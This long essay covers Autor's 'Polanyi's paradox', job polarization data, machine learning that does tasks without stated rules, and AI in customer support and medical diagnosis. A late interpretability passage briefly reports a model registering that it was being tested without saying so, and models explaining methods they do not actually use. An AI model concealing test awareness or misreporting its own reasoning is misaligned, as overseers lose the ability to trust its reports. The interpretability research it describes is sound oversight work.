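# Polanyi's paradox in David Autor's work, and whether machine learning overcomes it

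## Autor's 2014 argument: why tasks people cannot explain resisted computers

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used the name "Polanyi's paradox" for a limit on automation. He argued that people cannot program a computer to do a task if nobody can state the rules for it. He used this limit to explain which jobs computers had taken over in the previous few decades and which they had not. Programs that learn from examples have since cast doubt on this limit, and Autor has revised his view of it.

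Explicit knowledge is what a person can write down as rules or steps, such as long division or a recipe. Tacit knowledge is knowing how to do something without being able to state the rules one follows. The labour economist Michael Piore, in *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, cites Polanyi's examples of riding a bicycle and recognising a face. In a 1962 article, Polanyi offered a reason for the gap between knowing and telling. People can describe what they are attending to, but often cannot describe what they rely on while doing so. Someone who recognises a friend is attending to the friend, not to the distance between the friend's eyes. Polanyi was mainly interested in how scientists know things, and economists later applied his idea to the labour market.

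### Which tasks a programmer can write down

Autor, Levy and Murnane quoted Polanyi in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), eleven years before the paradox had a name. They asked which parts of a job a computer could do, and began with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. In their account, a modern computer is like the loom because its instructions must specify in advance what it will do in every contingency. They therefore called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules.

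Whether a task is routine depends on whether someone can write down how people do it, not on how dull or easy it is. Bookkeeping takes training but counts as routine. Driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque are easy for most adults, but neither was routine in 2003 because nobody could write down how people do them.

Non-routine tasks fall into two very different groups. Managers, engineers and lawyers mostly do abstract tasks, which need problem-solving, intuition, creativity or persuasion. Manual tasks, such as cleaning, cooking, guarding a building or looking after someone at home, need physical or social adaptability.

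The 2014 paper, which Autor wrote for a Federal Reserve symposium at Jackson Hole, builds on this scheme. To computerize a task, a programmer must first understand every step and then write a program that makes the machine simulate those steps. Programmers can do this for running a payroll, but not for cracking an egg on the rim of a bowl, naming a bird from a glimpse or writing a persuasive paragraph. Autor also cites an estimate by William Nordhaus that the real cost of a standard set of computations had fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand, with most of the fall coming after 1980. Employers therefore had a strong reason to replace workers with computers, but could do so only in tasks whose steps programmers could spell out.

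Routine tasks cluster in the middle of the wage scale, in clerical work, bookkeeping and repetitive production. Abstract tasks are mostly at the top and manual tasks mostly at the bottom. If computers gradually take over routine work, employment should shift from the middle to both ends, a pattern economists call job polarization.

Computer scientists already called much of this Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that computers can fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests but struggle with the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Autor preferred Polanyi's name because he thought it also explained the difficulty. People invented logic and arithmetic as formal tools for formal problems, so the rules were explicit from the start. Seeing, walking and common sense evolved, so programmers have to reverse-engineer them. Polanyi's name also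 covers highly skilled work such as forming a hypothesis, which a contrast between reasoning and movement leaves out.

### How a worker can gain when a machine takes part of the job

A machine substitutes for labour when it does a worker's task, and complements labour when it makes the worker's remaining tasks more valuable. Autor thought that journalists and expert commentators kept overlooking the complementary effect.

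His example is construction. Cranes, excavators and nail guns do much of what labourers once did by hand, and putting up a given building takes far fewer workers than it did fifty years earlier. But the machines produce nothing without people to guide them and judge what they should do. That judgement matters more with a front-end loader than with a shovel, because the loader can do much more good or harm in eight hours.

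Autor and colleagues had already put the idea into a small model in 2003. Output is

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

where R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is non-routine labour, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine work in production. The formula simply adds R and C together, so a computer is a perfect stand-in for a routine worker, and the routine wage has to follow the price of computing down. N multiplies the rest, which means that more computing makes each hour of non-routine work more productive. When the price of computing falls by 1%, the non-routine wage rises by about 1/β % relative to the routine wage (so by 2% if β is one half), and some workers switch from routine to non-routine tasks. These results follow from the assumptions, of course, and the assumptions leave manual non-routine work out altogether. The three economists thought computers did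 little to replace such work and little to help it.

Even where a machine does complement labour, the workers may not see the money. Autor gives three conditions.

- Workers have to supply the tasks that the machine makes more valuable. Someone who can handle a shovel but not an excavator will generally see their wages fall.
- Demand for the product has to hold up as productivity rises. Farming is the cautionary case, since output soared and households ended up spending a smaller share of their income on food.
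- New workers must not flood in. Autor cites a study of American estate agents in which rising house prices attracted so many newcomers that the average agent gained nothing.

Professionals do well on all three counts. Computers make information easier to get, so a doctor or lawyer can spend more time interpreting it and less time looking it up. Demand for medicine has grown as medicine has improved, and new entrants need five to ten years of training. Cleaners and waiters do badly, because a computer adds very little to what they can do in an hour and almost anyone who loses a clerical job can compete for theirs. Autor expected their numbers to grow, partly because richer households buy more services, but he did not expect their pay to rise much except when labour was scarce.

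### The employment record

Four middle-skill groups (sales, office and administrative work, production, and machine operators and labourers) made up 60% of US employment in 1979, 49% in 2007 and 46% in 2012. Autor found the same pattern in the 16 European countries he examined. Between 1993 and 2010, middle-wage occupations lost employment share in all 16, by about 5 to 15 percentage points, and low-wage occupations gained share in 14.

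These figures fit the argument, but they do not isolate computers as the cause. For a closer test, the 2003 paper by Autor and colleagues measured how much of each American industry's work was routine in 1960, before computers were common, and how much computing the industry had taken up by 1997. An industry with a routine share 10 points higher in 1960 ended up about 19 points higher in the ranking of computer use. This is decent evidence that industries with more rule-based work took up computers more, but the routine share accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between industries.

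After 2000, the US pattern no longer looked much like polarization, as Autor acknowledged. Low-wage jobs kept growing, but the best-paid fifth of occupations gained no share of employment between 1999 and 2007. He wrote that the U-shape now resembled "a downward ramp". Among college graduates, the share in abstract jobs fell by more than a percentage point from 1999 to 2012, while the share in manual jobs rose by 1.5 points.

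Autor doubted that demand for abstract work had slowed because computers had started doing it. Firms would then have been buying more computers, but investment in computers and software had dropped from almost 5% of GDP in 2000 to 3.5% in early 2014. He suspected that the slowdown came from the collapse of the dot-com bubble, together with the later financial crisis and competition from China, but admitted that he had no strong evidence for this. His theory still doesn't explain why demand for abstract work would stall while computing keeps getting cheaper.

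Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt had gone further in 2013. According to the summary in CEPR's *Don't Blame the Robots*, they argued that employment had been growing at the top and shrinking in the middle almost continuously since the 1950s, while wages rose quickly for everybody until the 1970s and then became much more unequal. The steady shift in employment therefore could not explain the change in wages.

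Autor replied that the employment share of service occupations was flat from 1959 to 1979 and rose quickly after that, so the growth in low-wage jobs was new even if the decline in middle-wage jobs was not. His critics dated this growth to the 2000s instead. They disagreed partly about how to adjust for changes in the official occupation codes. Autor conceded that nobody can build a fully consistent series over several decades, but he thought his critics' adjustments produced odd results.

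The critics have the stronger argument on wages. Pay in low-wage service jobs fell after 2000, while the number of those jobs was growing. Mishel made this point in the Economic Policy Institute's *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn't Present in the United States*, and added that most wage inequality arises within occupations, not between them. Autor attributed the fall in pay to displaced middle-skill workers crowding into low-wage jobs. He left readers to decide whether occupational shifts help explain wage inequality. Polanyi's paradox can still hold if the critics are right about wages, because it is a claim about which tasks a programmer can automate, not about what people earn for the other tasks.

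Rival explanations are harder to rule out. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, her commentary on Autor's paper of the same title, Lisa Lynch pointed to weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage, trade and changes in how firms organise work. She also ran a "completely unscientific" poll of the symposium's presenters, who on average attributed somewhat less than half of the rise in wage inequality to technology. The evidence she cites that is hardest to reconcile with Autor's argument is a study by Lindsay Oldenski, in which offshoring lowers wages in routine middle-skill jobs and raises them in low- and high-skill jobs. If firms can send routine work abroad as well as computerise it, either could explain a decline in middle-skill jobs.

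More recent data have not settled the matter. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) date American polarization to 2000–2016, a period that includes the years in which Mishel saw none. The disagreement may depend largely on how researchers sort jobs into skill groups, which Lynch had complained about. From 2016 to 2022, according to their figures as quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Changing US Labor Market* (2024), low- and middle-skilled jobs each fell by about 2 percentage points as a share of employment, and high-skilled jobs rose by slightly more than 4. Autor had predicted that polarization would eventually end because many middle-skill jobs would survive. Instead, growth at the bottom stopped while the middle kept shrinking.

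### Changing the surroundings instead of the machine

Engineers can sometimes automate a task without finding the rules that people follow. They change the surroundings until the work no longer requires flexibility. Autor calls this environmental control. For example, robots install windshields on car assembly lines, where each car arrives in the same position with the same empty frame. If the windshield breaks later, a human technician replaces it, because removing broken glass and preparing a used frame takes more adaptability than any robot had in 2014.

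Autor and colleagues classify moving a windshield into place on an assembly line as a routine task. So whether a task is routine depends partly on where it happens, and a firm can make non-routine work routine by rebuilding the workplace. They credit the point to Herbert Simon, who observed in 1960 that control of the environment is a substitute for flexibility. Roads are an example. Cars cannot drive on most natural ground, so people have paved a good deal of it.

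Amazon's warehouses show how far a workplace can be adapted to suit robots. Pickers in an ordinary warehouse run and climb among the shelves to find goods, and Autor saw no robot that could do their job at a workable cost. The robots of Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, instead drive under a free-standing rack of shelves, lift it and carry it across a level floor to a person. Software aims a laser pointer at the right item, and the person picks it up and packs it. The warehouse now needs much less human dexterity, even though nobody has worked out how a human hand grasps an unfamiliar object. Autor put Google's self-driving car in the same class because it relied on maps that people had prepared in advance.

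The paradox therefore protects workers less than it first appears to, because it prevents a task from being automated only as long as the task has to be done in its present surroundings.

### What Autor claimed, and what others took him to claim

Autor wrote that many familiar tasks "cannot currently be computerized because we don't know 'the rules'". "Currently" is a hedge, and the 2003 paper has a similar one, that non-routine cognitive tasks "do not (yet)" lend themselves to computerization. In both papers the obstacle is a particular way of programming, in which a person tells the machine every step. In 2014 Autor described machine learning as an attempted "end-run" around that obstacle.

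Piore reads Autor as making the much stronger claim that only people can build up and maintain tacit knowledge, and that machines "would never be a complete substitute" for this ability. The paper does not say this, though parts of it could have given that impression. Autor called the remaining challenges "immense" and forecast fairly confidently that a significant layer of middle-skill jobs would persist for decades because they mix technical tasks with human flexibility.

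John Danaher criticized Autor's forecast in a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He thought it unwise to infer the limits of future machines from those of present ones, and he saw no reason why engineers could not combine environmental control with machine learning. He also disliked the word "paradox", since nothing here contradicts itself. This seems right. People can do things they cannot explain, which makes those things hard to automate, but this is a practical constraint that may loosen when the methods change.

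Piore has a deeper objection, which is to dividing jobs into tasks at all. On the factory floors he studied, the engineers who designed a new machine would run it at first and then gradually hand it over to workers with less schooling. Those workers came to understand the machine in their own way, had great trouble putting that understanding into words, and often altered the equipment as they went along. A list of tasks misses this knowledge because the knowledge belongs to a group of people in a particular place. Autor partly agrees. He argues that splitting technical from personal work often ruins a service, as on a software helpline where the technician can only read from a screen. But Piore suspects that tacit knowledge may be easier to reach than formal knowledge for a program that matches each new problem against a vast library of solved ones.

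## How learning from examples removes the need for stated rules

A programmer who cannot write down the steps of a task can often still collect examples of people doing it well. In machine learning, the programmer writes a general procedure that adjusts a program until its answers match the ones in the examples, without having to spell out how the task is done.

### Fitting a function to labelled examples

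In supervised learning, each example pairs an input x_i, such as a photograph, with a label y_i, the answer a person gave for it, such as "chair". The program is a function f that turns any input into an output. Engineers choose its general form but leave it full of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is a search for weights that make the average error small:

(1/n) Σ loss(f(x_i), y_i)

Here n is the number of examples, and the loss measures how far the program's output is from the label, for instance as the square of the difference. The computer starts with arbitrary weights, calculates which small change to each one would lower the average loss, makes those changes and repeats. Nobody has to explain how to recognise a chair, because people only supply the labels, which they can do using knowledge they cannot put into words.

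In 2014, Autor used chairs to show why it is hard to write rules for recognizing objects. An engineer might write a rule that a chair has legs, arms, a seat and a back. This rule excludes the many chairs that lack one of these parts, but if the engineer makes the back optional, it starts to count tables as chairs. Any schoolchild can identify chairs more accurately than either version of the rule.

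The invented example below is far smaller than a real one. The computer has three facts about each object: whether it has legs, whether it has an upright back behind its main surface, and whether that surface is at about knee height. The hand-written rule calls an object a chair if it has all three features. The fitted score comes from training on only the first eight objects, using squared-error loss and labels of 1 for chairs and 0 for everything else.

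| Object | Legs | Back | Knee-height surface | People's label | Hand-written rule | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen chair | yes | yes | yes | chair | chair | 0.75 |
| Office chair on a column | no | yes | yes | chair | not a chair | 0.75 |
| Dressing table with mirror | yes | yes | no | not a chair | not a chair | 0.25 |
| Coffee table | yes | no | yes | not a chair | not a chair | 0.25 |
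| Dining table | yes | no | no | not a chair | not a chair | −0.25 |
| Cooker with splashback | no | yes | no | not a chair | not a chair | 0.25 |
| Storage trunk | no | no | yes | not a chair | not a chair | 0.25 |
| Traffic cone | no | no | no | not a chair | not a chair | −0.25 |
| Tub chair on a solid base (new) | no | yes | yes | chair | not a chair | 0.75 |
| Beanbag chair (new) | no | no | no | chair | not a chair | −0.25 |

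Training arrives at

score = −0.25 + (0 × legs) + (0.5 × back) + (0.5 × knee-height surface)

where each feature counts as 1 if the object has it and 0 if not. The program calls anything above 0.5 a chair. With all the weights at zero, the average error is 0.25, because two of the eight labels are 1 and every output is 0. Training brings it down to 0.0625, the lowest that a score of this form can reach. Legs end up with no weight because one in four of the objects with legs is a chair, and so is one in four of those without.

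The hand-written rule classifies seven of the ten objects correctly, and the score classifies nine correctly, including a tub chair that was not used in training. Both get the beanbag wrong because it has none of the three features.

An engineer could have come up with "a back and a knee-height surface" without training a model. Training becomes useful when there are too many features for a person to work out the rule. A photograph can have millions of pixels, and nobody knows how to combine them by hand into a test for chairs.

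### Learning from trial and feedback

Some tasks have no good human examples to copy. In reinforcement learning, the program tries an action, receives a score for the result and adjusts its weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. A chess program can learn this way by playing itself, since the rules determine who won. To show what the method might do in industry, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, point to a neural network at Google DeepMind. The company reported that the network cut the cost of cooling a data centre by 40% compared with the settings its engineers had chosen.

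A program that learns from feedback can therefore become better than the people who used to do the task. It still needs a result that someone or something can check, usually many times, but that is a weaker requirement than a stated method. For example, everyone can see when a rider has fallen off a bicycle, even though hardly anyone can explain how to balance on one.

### Autor's doubts in 2014

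Autor described this approach clearly but was not much impressed with the results. He found the learning programs of the time sometimes uncannily accurate, usually "only so-so", and occasionally unfathomable. IBM's Watson beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but in the same match it answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. Google researchers used 16,000 processors to identify cats in YouTube images, but Autor thought one of the cats looked like a pair of coffee cups.

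Autor also had a more principled doubt, that a program may be unable to infer an object's purpose from any number of pictures. He argued that something is a chair because somebody built it for a person to sit on. People seem to reason about how an object would fit the human body, which is how they know that a traffic cone would make a bad seat. He suspected that engineers would find it extremely hard to build such reasoning into a program that had to work for a large range of objects.

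This argument is weaker than it looks, because an object's purpose can show in its shape or surroundings. Chairs have knee-height surfaces because of the length of human legs, so a program can use that height to help recognize chairs without any notion of sitting. A beanbag's shape doesn't show its purpose, but photographs of people slumped in one may. Autor's definition doesn't quite work either, since a toilet, his other example of an object that looks like a chair, is also built for a person to sit on. (The fitted score above would get it wrong too, since a toilet with a cistern scores 0.75.) Defining a chair by its purpose is another attempt to state a rule that people know only tacitly.

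His other doubt, which he attributed to some computer scientists, has held up better. They suspected that machine learning would only ever be right on average and would miss many of the most important exceptions. In the formula for training, a kind of case that turns up once in 10,000 examples makes up one ten-thousandth of the average, so a program can get it wrong every time and still be 99.99% accurate. Engineers can collect more of the rare cases or give them extra weight, but only if they know which ones to look for.

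The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2021 that surgical ink on the skin beside harmless moles easily misled a commercially approved program for detecting melanoma. Any dermatologist knows that the ink is not part of the mole, but would be unlikely to mention it.

### How other economists replied

Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that machine learning circumvents Polanyi's paradox because the program infers the mapping from inputs to outputs, so nobody has to write it down. To try to work out which jobs this would affect, they took 964 occupations from O*NET, a US database that breaks each occupation into tasks, and traced the tasks to 2,069 work activities that occupations share. Crowd workers rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed with 23 statements about each activity. One consideration was whether anyone can measure the actions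 and their results well enough for a machine to learn how they are connected.

Tasks' scores for suitability for machine learning ranged from 2.38 to 4.48, with an average of 3.47. Among occupations, massage therapists had the lowest score, at 2.78, and concierges and mechanical drafters had the highest, at 3.90. Most occupations had some highly suitable tasks, but few if any had only suitable ones. The paper concluded that firms would have to split jobs up and regroup the tasks before they saw much benefit. Autor had expected many middle-skill jobs to survive because splitting them up ruins the service, so the two sides disagree as much about how firms can organize work as about what machines can do.

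The scores are weak evidence, though. They come from crowd workers' ratings of written descriptions, and nobody trained a program to do any of the tasks. Half of all occupations score between 3.40 and 3.50, which leaves little basis for a ranking, and the ranking puts undertakers third from the top. The authors also found almost no correlation between an occupation's score and its wage (−0.14), and took this to hint that machine learning would affect different workers than earlier computers did. But a correlation coefficient measures only a straight-line relationship, so it would also be close to zero if the most suitable jobs were bunched in the middle of the wage scale, where routine work was.

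The economist Daniel Susskind criticised the theory itself. In *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, Susskind (2017) lists tasks that were automated soon after Autor and his co-authors had considered them hard to automate. An early kind of driverless car appeared two years after their 2003 paper. An app that identifies birds came out in the same year that Autor used the task as an example. Two American restaurant chains announced 100,000 tablets for ordering and paying in the year that Autor and a co-author described waiting tables as hard to automate. The tablets are a poor example, because the customer now does part of the waiter's job and no machine has learned to do it. The restaurants changed the work environment instead, much as Amazon did with its warehouses.

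Susskind sees two possible explanations for such surprises. Autor's is that learning programs infer the rules people unknowingly follow, so the tasks were more routine than anyone realised. Susskind's own is that a machine can follow rules quite unlike a person's. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by evaluating 200 million positions a second, which no human player does. A more recent program, trained on 129,450 past cases, matched dermatologists at judging from a picture whether a patch of skin was cancerous. Susskind describes it as searching through those cases for similar ones. In fact, a trained network uses weights set during training and doesn't search the past cases, but this hardly affects his point.

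He is right about the logic. Training selects for any function whose outputs match the labels, whether or not it resembles human thinking. Deep Blue suggests that even conventional programming never had to imitate human thinking, so Autor's 2014 account of programming, in which the machine simulates the steps a person would take, was too narrow.

In place of Autor's distinction, Susskind proposes that machines replace workers in tasks that are "routinisable", meaning that somebody can compose a routine, of any kind, that lets a machine do them. This definition is nearly circular. Unlike Autor's distinction, which was wrong in some cases, it gives little basis for predicting which tasks machines will be able to do. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *What will remain for people to do*, Susskind stops looking for a boundary and assumes that machines will gradually and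 unpredictably take over more and more tasks.

Daron Acemoglu, another economist at MIT, distinguishes tasks that are easy for AI to learn from tasks that are hard. In hard tasks, the right decision depends on many details of the context, and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. His *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates the economy-wide productivity gain from AI by multiplying the share of tasks it affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI cut costs by a tenth in tasks that make up a twentieth of the economy, for example, productivity would rise by about 0.5%. Acemoglu estimates a gain of at most 0.66% over ten years, and he thinks even that may be too high because the early evidence comes from easy-to-learn tasks.

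When a manager chooses which of two people to promote, nobody finds out how the other one would have done, so there is no correct label to train on and no reliable way to score the choice afterwards. Methodical economists on both sides seem to see measurable results as the important condition, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues also made them a criterion.

A program can still learn a task that has no clear measure of success. It can copy what experienced managers decide, mistakes included. Developers can also ask people which of two outputs is better and train the program on their choices, as they do with chatbots. The judges need not explain their choices, so the program can learn their tacit sense of quality just as it learns their tacit knowledge of chairs. But it learns what the judges approve of, and they may well approve of bad decisions if the results take years to show. Acemoglu's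 argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that machines will greatly outdo people at such tasks than to think machines cannot do them at all. His 0.66% figure deserves less weight than his reasoning because it depends on estimates of what AI could do in 2024 or earlier.

### Three meanings of "overcome"

When economists say that machine learning has overcome Polanyi's paradox, or, in Autor's later phrase, "arguably overcome" it, they could mean three different things.

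They could mean that a machine can do a task even though nobody has stated the rules for it. Supervised learning does this, and the chair score is a very small example. This meaning fits Autor's 2014 argument best, because he defined the paradox as a limit on what people can program. It is also what Brynjolfsson and colleagues meant by "circumvent".

They could mean that the machine does the task reliably, including in unusual cases. An employer who wants to do without the worker often needs that reliability. The training formula doesn't guarantee it, so people have to test for it one task at a time.

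Overcoming the paradox could also mean that somebody can now state the rules. Autor's phrase "inferring the rules that we tacitly apply" suggests that training turns tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. In the chair example it does, because anyone can read the three weights. But a large model has billions of weights, and they don't amount to a set of stated rules.

### Polanyi's revenge

In a 2014 footnote, Autor called it "a lovely irony" that learning programs cannot tell programmers why they do what they do. He has since used the term "Polanyi's revenge" for this reversal of the paradox, in which computers know more than they can tell us.

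Anyone who reads the weights of the chair score can predict that it will wrongly reject beanbags and accept toilets. When nobody can read a program, people mostly discover such mistakes by testing for them or after the mistakes have caused harm.

Kambhampati used the phrase in a different sense in his Communications of the ACM article, *Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge*. He complained that engineers were so fond of learning from data that they used it even where people could state the rules. Researchers had trained a program to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples instead of giving it the puzzle's simple rules. Companies were converting their written procedures into data so that a program could relearn them. He compared this to a new employee who refuses all advice and insists on working out how the company operates by watching. Part of the complaint is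 now out of date, since anyone can give a language model written instructions. He also worried that a system that forms its own representations from raw data will reason in ways people cannot follow, and this concern remains valid.

For *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers examined the internal activity of the company's language model Claude while it added 36 and 59. One set of computations estimated the size of the answer, another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. This is better evidence for Susskind's view than his own examples, because the researchers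 looked inside the model and found a method that nobody had taught it. It also means that a model's fluent explanation may describe how people do the task rather than how the model does it.

Looking inside a neural network is slow, however. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand what happened on a prompt of a few dozen words, and even then they saw only a fraction of the computation. It can also mislead. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods for explaining neural networks produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, using standard statistics, found activity that seemed to track human emotions. An explanation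 therefore has to perform better than a specific alternative before anyone should believe it.

A newer approach is to train a model to describe a language model's internal activity in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two copies of a language model in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One turns a snapshot of the original model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Both are scored on how closely the rebuilt numbers match the originals, so they learn from feedback without human examples of correct descriptions. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had registered that it was being tested when its answers did not mention it. But a description can allow a good reconstruction without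 being a true account of why the model acted as it did, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods.

By the end of 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks to concentrating on safety work that could produce results within about 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year before, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

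Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, he argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, and that the field misread its early evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one well-known image model made sense to researchers, but he reports that ordinary improvements to the design make 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to falls short of explaining how billions of weights together produce a diagnosis or a paragraph. Polanyi himself thought that knowing the physiology of one's body was altogether different from knowing how to use it.

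## Which of the resistant tasks machines now perform

In 2014, Autor named several tasks that people do without knowing the rules, among them writing a persuasive paragraph, developing a hypothesis, organising a closet and cracking an egg. He thought computers were often "less sophisticated than preschool age children" at such tasks. That is no longer true of writing or developing hypotheses, and an employer can use a program for either without knowing how it works, as long as it does the job. Computers still lag at organising closets and cracking eggs, mainly because there is much less data on these tasks for them to learn from.

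### Writing to customers

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, which includes many tactful emails. As Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) point out in *Generative AI at Work*, a model asked to write a note refusing an employee a raise will probably produce a professional and conciliatory one, although no programmer has defined what makes a note professional. Their study examines a harder kind of writing, customer support, in which the reply has to solve someone's problem.

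The job was technical support by chat for a large American software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered questions from small American businesses about things like payroll, taxes and locked accounts. A session lasted about 40 minutes, mostly spent finding out what was wrong. The AI tool followed the chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Its developers built it by training OpenAI's GPT-3 further on past chats, labelled with how long they took and whether they solved the problem. They gave extra weight to chats by the best agents.

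The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Agents first had to attend a three-hour training session, and only two people ran these sessions, so colleagues on the same team started at different times. In the average team, 5% of agents had the tool in October 2020 and 70% had it in January 2021. The researchers could therefore compare the change in an agent's output with the change among agents who were still waiting. They estimated

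y_it = δ_t + α_i + β × AI_it + γ × X_it + ε_it

where y_it is the number of problems that agent i solved per hour in month t, and AI_it is 1 if the agent had the tool and 0 if not. The term δ_t absorbs anything that affected everyone that month, such as tax season, and α_i absorbs how good the agent was to begin with. X_it stands for the agent's time in the job, and ε_it is whatever remains unexplained. If agents with and without the tool would otherwise have improved at the same rate, β is the effect of the tool.

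The data cover about 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 received the tool. The tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by an estimated 0.30, a gain of 15% on the earlier average of 1.97. Less-skilled agents gained 30%, and the weakest fifth gained 36%. The best fifth solved no more problems per hour than before, and their resolution rate and customer ratings fell slightly. (The 2023 working paper had put the gains at 14% on average and 34% for novices and less-skilled agents.) New agents who had the tool from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate.

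Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool passed on the habits of the best agents. Several findings fit this explanation:

- The best agents had little to gain from seeing their own habits repeated back to them.
- Weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones.
- Agents who followed the most suggestions gained close to 25%, against 10% for those who followed the fewest.
- When the tool crashed, agents who had used it for some months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, so they seem to have learned something.

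The four findings are not conclusive, because crashes were rare and agents who take advice may differ from those who don't. But all four together would be hard to explain if the tool had only helped people type faster.

Some of what the tool passed on was not really tacit. The best agents ask more questions before offering a solution, a practice the researchers can describe in one sentence. Managers could have described it too, but they had little time for coaching and often just told agents to reduce their handling time. It is much harder to write down when another question will help and when it will annoy an impatient customer.

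Agents followed only 38% of the suggestions on average, so the study doesn't show that a machine could do the job alone. Agents with an AI assistant also don't seem to become passive. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where they replied faster and took a larger part in the conversation, even in its later stages, when they no longer had the assistant.

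### Diagnosis as forming a hypothesis

Doctors develop a hypothesis whenever they diagnose a puzzling patient. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes how Microsoft researchers tested machines on this task, using 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The doctor or program being evaluated has to ask questions, order medical tests and judge when there is enough evidence for a final diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file reveals each finding only on request.

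Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of the journal's cases and 80% of a separate set from an emergency department, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that general practitioners and general internists, who could look things up, got 36% of the journal's cases right, and that the system was 1.7 times as accurate as the doctors in the emergency cases.

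MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, one chooses up to three tests per round, one looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis, one tracks costs and one checks the work. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a patient with weak legs, repeated falls, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 on its own ordered a series of tests for a nerve disorder and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO flagged scurvy as a possibility because the patient had had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit, and a vitamin C test confirmed it.

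The five roles are explicit knowledge. Someone wrote down that a good diagnostician should look for contrary evidence, much as a medical school might teach it. Nobody wrote rules for recognising scurvy in that mix of symptoms, and this ability comes from the trained model. IT之家 adds that, by the study's own data, much of the improvement came from better underlying models, and Microsoft's arrangement of roles added to it. Learning from examples therefore probably accounts for most of the improvement.

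The comparison with doctors, 83% against 36%, is less impressive than it looks, because patients with such obscure diseases would normally see a specialist or a team of them, and the study tested no specialists. The cases were also simulated, so the diagnoses had no effect on anyone's health. Microsoft plans a hospital study in which real patients use the system.

An earlier *Science* study, by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, tested AI in conditions closer to ordinary practice. It included patients treated in the hospital's emergency department, and the researchers graded diagnoses at three points between triage and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model was right or nearly right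 in 67% of cases, and physicians in 55%. The gap is much smaller than Microsoft's, but I would expect that for everyday cases, which are most of what a hospital sees.

The machine also had an advantage in both studies. Slashdot's *In Real-World Test, an AI Model Did Better Than ER Doctors* (2026) notes that the Boston model worked from text alone, whereas clinicians also use images, sounds and nonverbal cues. Before a finding enters the file, a nurse or doctor has to look at the patient and decide what is worth writing down. That also takes tacit skill, and neither study tested whether a machine could do it.

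In mathematics, everything relevant to a problem is already written down. AI systems have now proved results that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a program can learn from far more attempts than any person could review.

### Driving and working with the hands

Autor discounted Google's self-driving car in 2014 because it depended on prepared maps. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has carried paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel since 2020. Autor's point about maps still partly holds, since Waymo maps a city in detail before it offers rides there. But a map doesn't show a pedestrian about to step off the kerb, or a lane that a road crew closed that morning. The car has to handle those with its sensors and what it has learned from recorded and simulated driving. Unusual road closures are especially hard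 because they vary so much that each kind makes up only a tiny part of the training data.

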